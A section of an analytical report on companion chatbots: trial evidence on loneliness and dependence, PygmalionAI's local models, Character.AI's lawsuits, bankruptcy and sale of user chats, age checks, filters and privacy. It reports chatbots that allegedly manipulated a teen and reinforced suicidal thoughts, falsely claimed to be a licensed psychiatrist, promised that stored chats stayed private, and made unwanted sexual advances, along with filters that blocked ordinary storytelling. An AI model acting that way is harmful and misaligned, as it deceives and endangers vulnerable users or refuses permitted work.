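In February 2026, one in five US adults under 30 said they used chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Most of them are presumably not dependent on chatbots.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness, particularly when users felt heard. It also reports that people turned to companions because they were lonely, and that continued use could then deepen their disconnection from others. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported both less loneliness and more problematic use.

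Two large randomised trials help to separate cause from correlation. The first, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. It randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation.

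By the end of the study, participants were slightly less lonely on average but also spent slightly less time socialising with people. Both changes were tiny, with regression coefficients of −0.02. Every participant used a chatbot, so the study can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change or something else did, such as the season.

More worryingly, people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. Of the four outcomes, dependence had the largest coefficient, 0.10. But participants chose how long to talk, so this is a correlation. Heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may talk for longer.

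In the randomised comparisons, text led to more dependence than either voice at average levels of use, even though one voice was designed to be emotionally engaging. It seems that sounding more human doesn't necessarily make a chatbot more habit-forming. Personal conversations led to slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones but less dependence.

The second trial is more relevant to companion AI because it varied how much the model behaved like a companion. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted the internal calculations of an open-weight model from Meta's Llama family to make five versions, whose behaviour ranged from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one version and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes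 every weekday for four weeks.

The relationship-seeking versions caused more attachment than the colder ones. People who used them were sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and became more interested in having an AI companion in future. The relationship-seeking versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. They improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

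Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of all participants as showing signs of dependency because they wanted the AI more over time while liking it less. That figure includes people who talked to the cold versions, and it is based on questionnaire answers, not clinical diagnoses. Comparing the versions is more informative. For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. When people also discussed emotional topics, it was one more for every 11.

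A smaller trial found less cause for concern. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

Three or four weeks may be too short. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people with less human contact reported lower well-being. The indirect link between chatbot use and well-being was very small, about −0.02 on a standardised scale.

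Zhang and colleagues interpret this as chatbots displacing human contact, but the study can't establish that. They measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they couldn't check whether it had fallen. People who were already isolated may have used chatbots more. The researchers also lost 63% of the original participants, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform, and a statistical correction can't fully make up for that loss. One result counts against their interpretation, since 108 of the 439 people who returned, about a quarter, had stopped using the service.

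The evidence is weaker still for children because both large trials and the Character.AI study recruited adults. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54% of children who used AI daily said they felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. A fifth of AI users said a month without it would be hard. The survey covered every kind of AI, including homework help, and its organisers say it can't determine cause.

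Together, the trials give good evidence that a companion's manner can make users attached to it within weeks. The evidence that companions cause lasting loneliness or lower well-being is much weaker and consists mostly of small correlations.

### What is known about PygmalionAI's users

None of these studies measured how a Pygmalion model affects the people who talk to it. The Llama trial came closest, but the researchers ran the model themselves and monitored participants' welfare. When someone runs Pygmalion at home, no operator checks their age, notices a suicidal message or records how many hours they spend in conversation, so harm is harder to prevent and to measure. The chat software may save the conversations, but only the user or someone else with access to the computer could read them.

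Local use removes a financial incentive to make companions addictive. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, warned in Weiss and Sternlicht's investigation that for-profit sex chatbots could be "fine-tuned to be addictive". PygmalionAI earns nothing when people spend more time using its models on their own computers. But a developer can still produce an unhealthy companion unintentionally. PygmalionAI released Eleusis because testers liked it, but first impressions are a poor guide to what a companion will be like after a month. In the Llama trial, the warm versions' lead in how engaging people found them fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth.

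Running a model locally takes a suitable computer, the right files and some patience, which probably keeps out some minors, especially younger children. A determined teenager with a gaming computer could manage it, and Graphika found experienced users helping novices. Hosted sites remove most of this barrier. PygmalionAI's own site offers its characters through a browser, so a minor who would never install a model may still be able to use one there.

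A brief search of the web and research papers found no injury or lawsuit involving PygmalionAI, only cases against other companies. This is weak evidence of safety, because the project has far fewer known users than Character.AI, and a family might not know which model a relative had been using or whom to sue. Anyone could easily reduce some of the uncertainty by downloading Pygmalion-3 and asking it Wei and colleagues' 5,000 questions. Finding out how it affects people would require recruiting those who use it at home and following them for a year or more.

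## Character.AI's lawsuits and bankruptcy, and the case for user control

Character.AI has faced some of the best-known lawsuits over companion AI, and it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Supporters of company control over companions and supporters of user control can both cite its history. Families and state officials could sue the company, and it could change its service for every user at once. But it also stored its users' chats and included them in the sale of its business.

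### The lawsuits and the end of open-ended chat for minors

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that a manipulative chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, according to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026). Families in Texas, New York and Colorado also sued over alleged harm to young people.

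The company asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case, partly on free-speech grounds. It compared talking to its characters with talking to computer-controlled characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on 21 May 2025. She declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech, but she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive that output, according to the law firm Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). The free-speech group FIRE filed a brief urging the court to permit an immediate appeal. The brief, described in FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, argued that the First Amendment must protect AI output like expression created with any other tool.

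The case later settled, leaving the question open. The part of the ruling about users may matter more for local use. A right to receive a chatbot's output belongs to the user, so someone running Pygmalion at home could in principle claim it, although Conway was only considering a company's defence.

In November 2025, with these cases pending, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company called this one of several "extraordinary steps" and said it was the right thing to do. Several states were already investigating the company, so outside pressure probably contributed to the decision.

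A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had settled with Character.AI, its two founders and Google. ABC 17 News reported that the defendants had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available, and no trial tested the families' allegations.

The settlements didn't end Character.AI's legal trouble. On 8 January, Kentucky sued the company, becoming the first state to sue over harm from chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Its attorney general alleges that the service lacked meaningful age checks and effective filters, and that the company used children's emotional disclosures to improve its model while concealing this.

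Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May, alleging that a character posed as a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake Pennsylvania licence number (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI Alleging AI Chatbot Unlawfully Presented Itself as Licensed*). Neither a filter on sexual content nor a ban on minors would prevent that.

### The bankruptcy and the sale of the chats

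On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision. It had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company also cited "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Faisal (2026) reports in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The lawsuits evidently contributed, but a company losing that much might have failed without them, so the bankruptcy is poor evidence that safety rules make hosted companions unaffordable.

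Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to protect users in any sale. They pointed out that the company had restricted minors voluntarily and that a future owner could reverse the restrictions, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

Their concern grew in November, when Character.AI chose an opening bidder for its app and user data. The bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had existed for one day and offered $10 million in cash. The sale would have included private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, and the buyer would not have had to honour data deletion requests, according to Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*.

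The chats came with users' profiles and IP addresses, and the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. Yet the company had told users in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration," according to Constantin (2026) in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected. The judge approved the opening bid only on condition that Character.AI reveal its backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, according to Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

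The auction went ahead on 1 December. Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million. Faisal reports that the licence doesn't include user data or finished models. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says that Smirks and Pangs will receive adults' accounts, characters and chat histories, but no accounts of users under 18 or their associated data.

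The company says the deal is not a sale of user data, because the buyer intends to keep the service running. State regulators were still pushing back after the auction, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The court has scheduled a hearing on both deals for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

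If the court approves the sale on these terms, the states will have won substantial protection for children. But the exclusion presumably depends on the ages in the company's records, so it could miss children who registered as adults.

Character.AI says it trains its models on users' interactions, and Jones argues that deleting a child's chats wouldn't remove what a model had learned from them. He wants the court to pause the sale until it is clear how the company built its models. He cites two cases in which the US Federal Trade Commission ordered companies to destroy models built with improperly obtained data, including one against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app for children.

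A regulator could enforce such an order against Character.AI because the company runs its models on computers it controls. An order against PygmalionAI, which also trained on Character.AI chats, would be much less effective because its models are already public.

The episode supports both sides. A parent who objects to a local model has no company to sue and can't get a rule changed for all its users, but no buyer can acquire chats that a user has kept only at home. The states' warning about a future owner supports neither side as clearly. It shows that a company's voluntary limits may last only as long as its current management, but the states propose binding the next operator rather than giving users control.

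### Adults' freedom to choose their fiction

The people who make and use unrestricted characters mostly defend them as private fiction for adults. In 404 Media's 2023 article *DIY Chatbots Unleash Large Language Models’ Repressed Sexuality*, one maker said people use the bots to explore desires they would be too nervous or embarrassed to try in real life. Several people in the community joked that "bots made them gay" because they could explore their feelings safely. Another user called the role-play harmless as long as people follow the law. FIRE's position gives this view a legal basis, because the government needs a strong reason to restrict what adults read if AI output is protected expression.

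These accounts come from enthusiasts and don't show how often such role-play helps people. But an argument from freedom doesn't depend on whether it helps, just as adults don't have to prove a benefit to read violent or explicit novels.

A downloadable file can't check whether its user is an adult. In August 2025, a group of attorneys general told AI companies to "Err on the side of child safety, always", in a letter published by their national association, NAAG (2025). Publishing weights without any age check does the opposite, even if the publisher doesn't intend it. A site that reliably admitted only adults would satisfy most of the argument for adult freedom without unrestricted downloads.

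How much this counts against PygmalionAI depends on how many minors would use a local model if they couldn't use a hosted one. If most teenagers find it easier to lie about their age on a website than to run a model themselves, restricting downloads would protect few of them and burden every adult user. Local models will matter more if hosted services become good at checking ages, because running one will be one of the remaining ways to avoid the check.

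### Filters, and adult modes as a compromise

Users also complain that filters damage stories that have nothing to do with sex. 404 Media's *‘No Bot is Themselves Anymore’* describes complaints from about June 2024. One Character.AI user said they didn't use the site for "spicy things", but the filter kept interfering and their *Street Fighter* character would no longer fight. Another user wanted darker plots because "not every story is sparkles and fun".

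It is hard to tell how much of this came from the filter. Character.AI denied making major changes and suggested some users might have encountered a test version. A weaker model or one with less memory could also produce dull characters.

Some makers go further and say that removing content harms a model's abilities in general. One told 404 Media that companies were "lobotomizing the models". PygmalionAI's experience with Metharme supports the narrower claim that refusals learned in training can spread to role-play. The general claim is doubtful, because the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* did little harm to performance on unrelated tasks. Removing sexual content might do more harm, but the makers offered only their own impressions as evidence.

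A service could address much of this complaint with better filters while keeping central control. It could judge scenes in context, allowing a sword fight but blocking instructions for self-harm. It could also let verified adults turn some filters off, which is close to what the Character.AI petitioners wanted in 2023.

Such an adult mode needs an age check, but companies have so far been more willing to exclude minors than to give adults the freedom that might justify the check. Meta and Character.AI had both barred minors from their chatbots by February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* reports that in May, Character.AI's users were complaining about new content restrictions as well as "invasive" age verification.

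Commercial pressure partly explains this. 404 Media argued in 2023 that Character.AI couldn't become very sexual without upsetting investors and risking its place in mobile app stores. A company that depends less on investors or app stores could offer an adult mode more easily.

An adult mode also creates a serious privacy risk. If the service checks identity documents and keeps a record linking them to the account, it connects a person's legal name to their sexual fantasies. A check that confirms only that someone is over 18, and then discards the document, would be much safer, but the operator would still hold the chats.

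### Privacy, and who can respond to a crisis

"With hosted options, your safety is never guaranteed," one maker told 404 Media in 2023, because a curious employee might be reading what users write. Three years later, Character.AI's bankruptcy made this argument much stronger, because users' chats became part of a company's assets.

Users may also have believed that their chats were more private than they were. Jones reports that when two consumer groups tested a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist, it promised that anything the user shared "stays just between you and me". The company stored every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. Some of the company's critics share this concern, including Garcia (2025), who objected in her US Senate testimony to chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric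 profile of our kids".

But an operator that can't read a conversation also can't respond when a user writes about suicide. Giella reports that earlier in 2026, Character.AI described stronger monitoring of conversations and new measures to direct users who express thoughts of self-harm to mental health resources. A user running a local model gets only whatever help the model happens to write.

The two concerns are closely connected because an operator has to identify people in danger to help them, and doing so creates a list of vulnerable people. Character.AI's risk scores formed such a list, and the proposed sale included them. An operator could reduce this risk by deleting such records quickly and accepting a binding ban on selling them. It could also show a crisis line automatically without keeping a permanent score.

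Local chat software could do something similar by checking conversations on the user's computer for signs of suicidal thoughts and displaying a helpline number, without sending anything to a company. The user could switch this off, and it couldn't alert another person, but it would be better than nothing for people who left it on. Users would therefore not have to give up all crisis help to keep their chats private, although a company that monitors conversations can do more.

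The privacy argument for open-weight models applies only when both the chat program and the model run on the user's machine, and many people who use these models don't run both. Someone who talks to a Pygmalion model on PygmalionAI's or SpicyChat's site is sending messages to an operator, just as on Character.AI. A 404 Media reporter ran the chat program SillyTavern locally, but it sent the conversation to a large language model run by a company such as OpenAI.

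### Companions that a company can change

The clearest evidence of distress comes from Replika, a companion app whose users often formed romantic relationships with their chatbots. In early 2023, some users who did not want sexual role-play complained that their companions were making aggressive advances. The company then tightened its filters and removed some of the companions' romantic behaviour for everyone, including people who valued it. 404 Media reports that many users were "thrown into crisis" because characters they had known for months or years now seemed to reject them.

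This was a foreseeable effect of changing every companion at once. The complaint was legitimate, but the company's remedy also affected users who hadn't complained. Someone running a downloaded model would have kept the same companion.

Later changes at Character.AI seem to have caused more irritation than distress. In June 2024, a 28-year-old user noticed that several versions of Astarion, a character from the game *Baldur's Gate 3*, had become interchangeable and remembered only the last message or two. She called it a bummer and said it didn't affect her much, but she understood how it could affect others. Another user said the filter was boring and didn't affect them mentally.

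In May 2026, the company replaced several models that users liked with a set called PipSqueak 2. Its feedback thread drew about 1,000 comments, almost all negative, though the commenters may not represent users as a whole. Users who preferred the old models had little choice once those models were gone.

Companies that supply the underlying models can also cut people off from their characters. Many character makers relied on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and could lose access to a character they had spent months developing if they were banned for breaking the rules. In 2023, OpenAI sent Janitor AI a cease-and-desist letter, which forced the site to run its own model. Open weights protect both individuals and small services from being cut off this way.

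Permanence may be bad for some users, though. One person told 404 Media about people who become strongly attached to particular bots and role-play only with them, and suggested that with a chatbot "the fantasy can go on indefinitely". A change to the service can interrupt that. One popular post after the 2026 changes was titled "I'm no longer addicted, I guess". It may have been a joke, but a worse product plausibly helped some people leave.

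This is still a weak reason to give companies the power to alter companions. Character.AI didn't change its models to treat dependence, and an abrupt change can hurt the most attached users, as Replika's did. But a company that wanted to help could reduce someone's use gradually or encourage them to contact friends. When a companion runs on a home computer, only the dependent user can decide to stop, and they can edit the character so it never suggests stopping. None of these reports compared users of permanent companions with users of changeable ones, so it isn't clear which group ends up more dependent.

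A local companion isn't perfectly permanent either. It loses track of old conversations, and its owner may be tempted by a newer model. But the owner decides when to switch and can go back to the old model.

Hosted services could give users some of this control by announcing changes in advance, letting users export their characters, and keeping old models available. Keeping the old model matters most to users attached to a character, because an exported character card preserves the description but not the model that shaped how the character behaved. But running an old model costs money, and a company losing millions of dollars a month is unlikely to do it for them.
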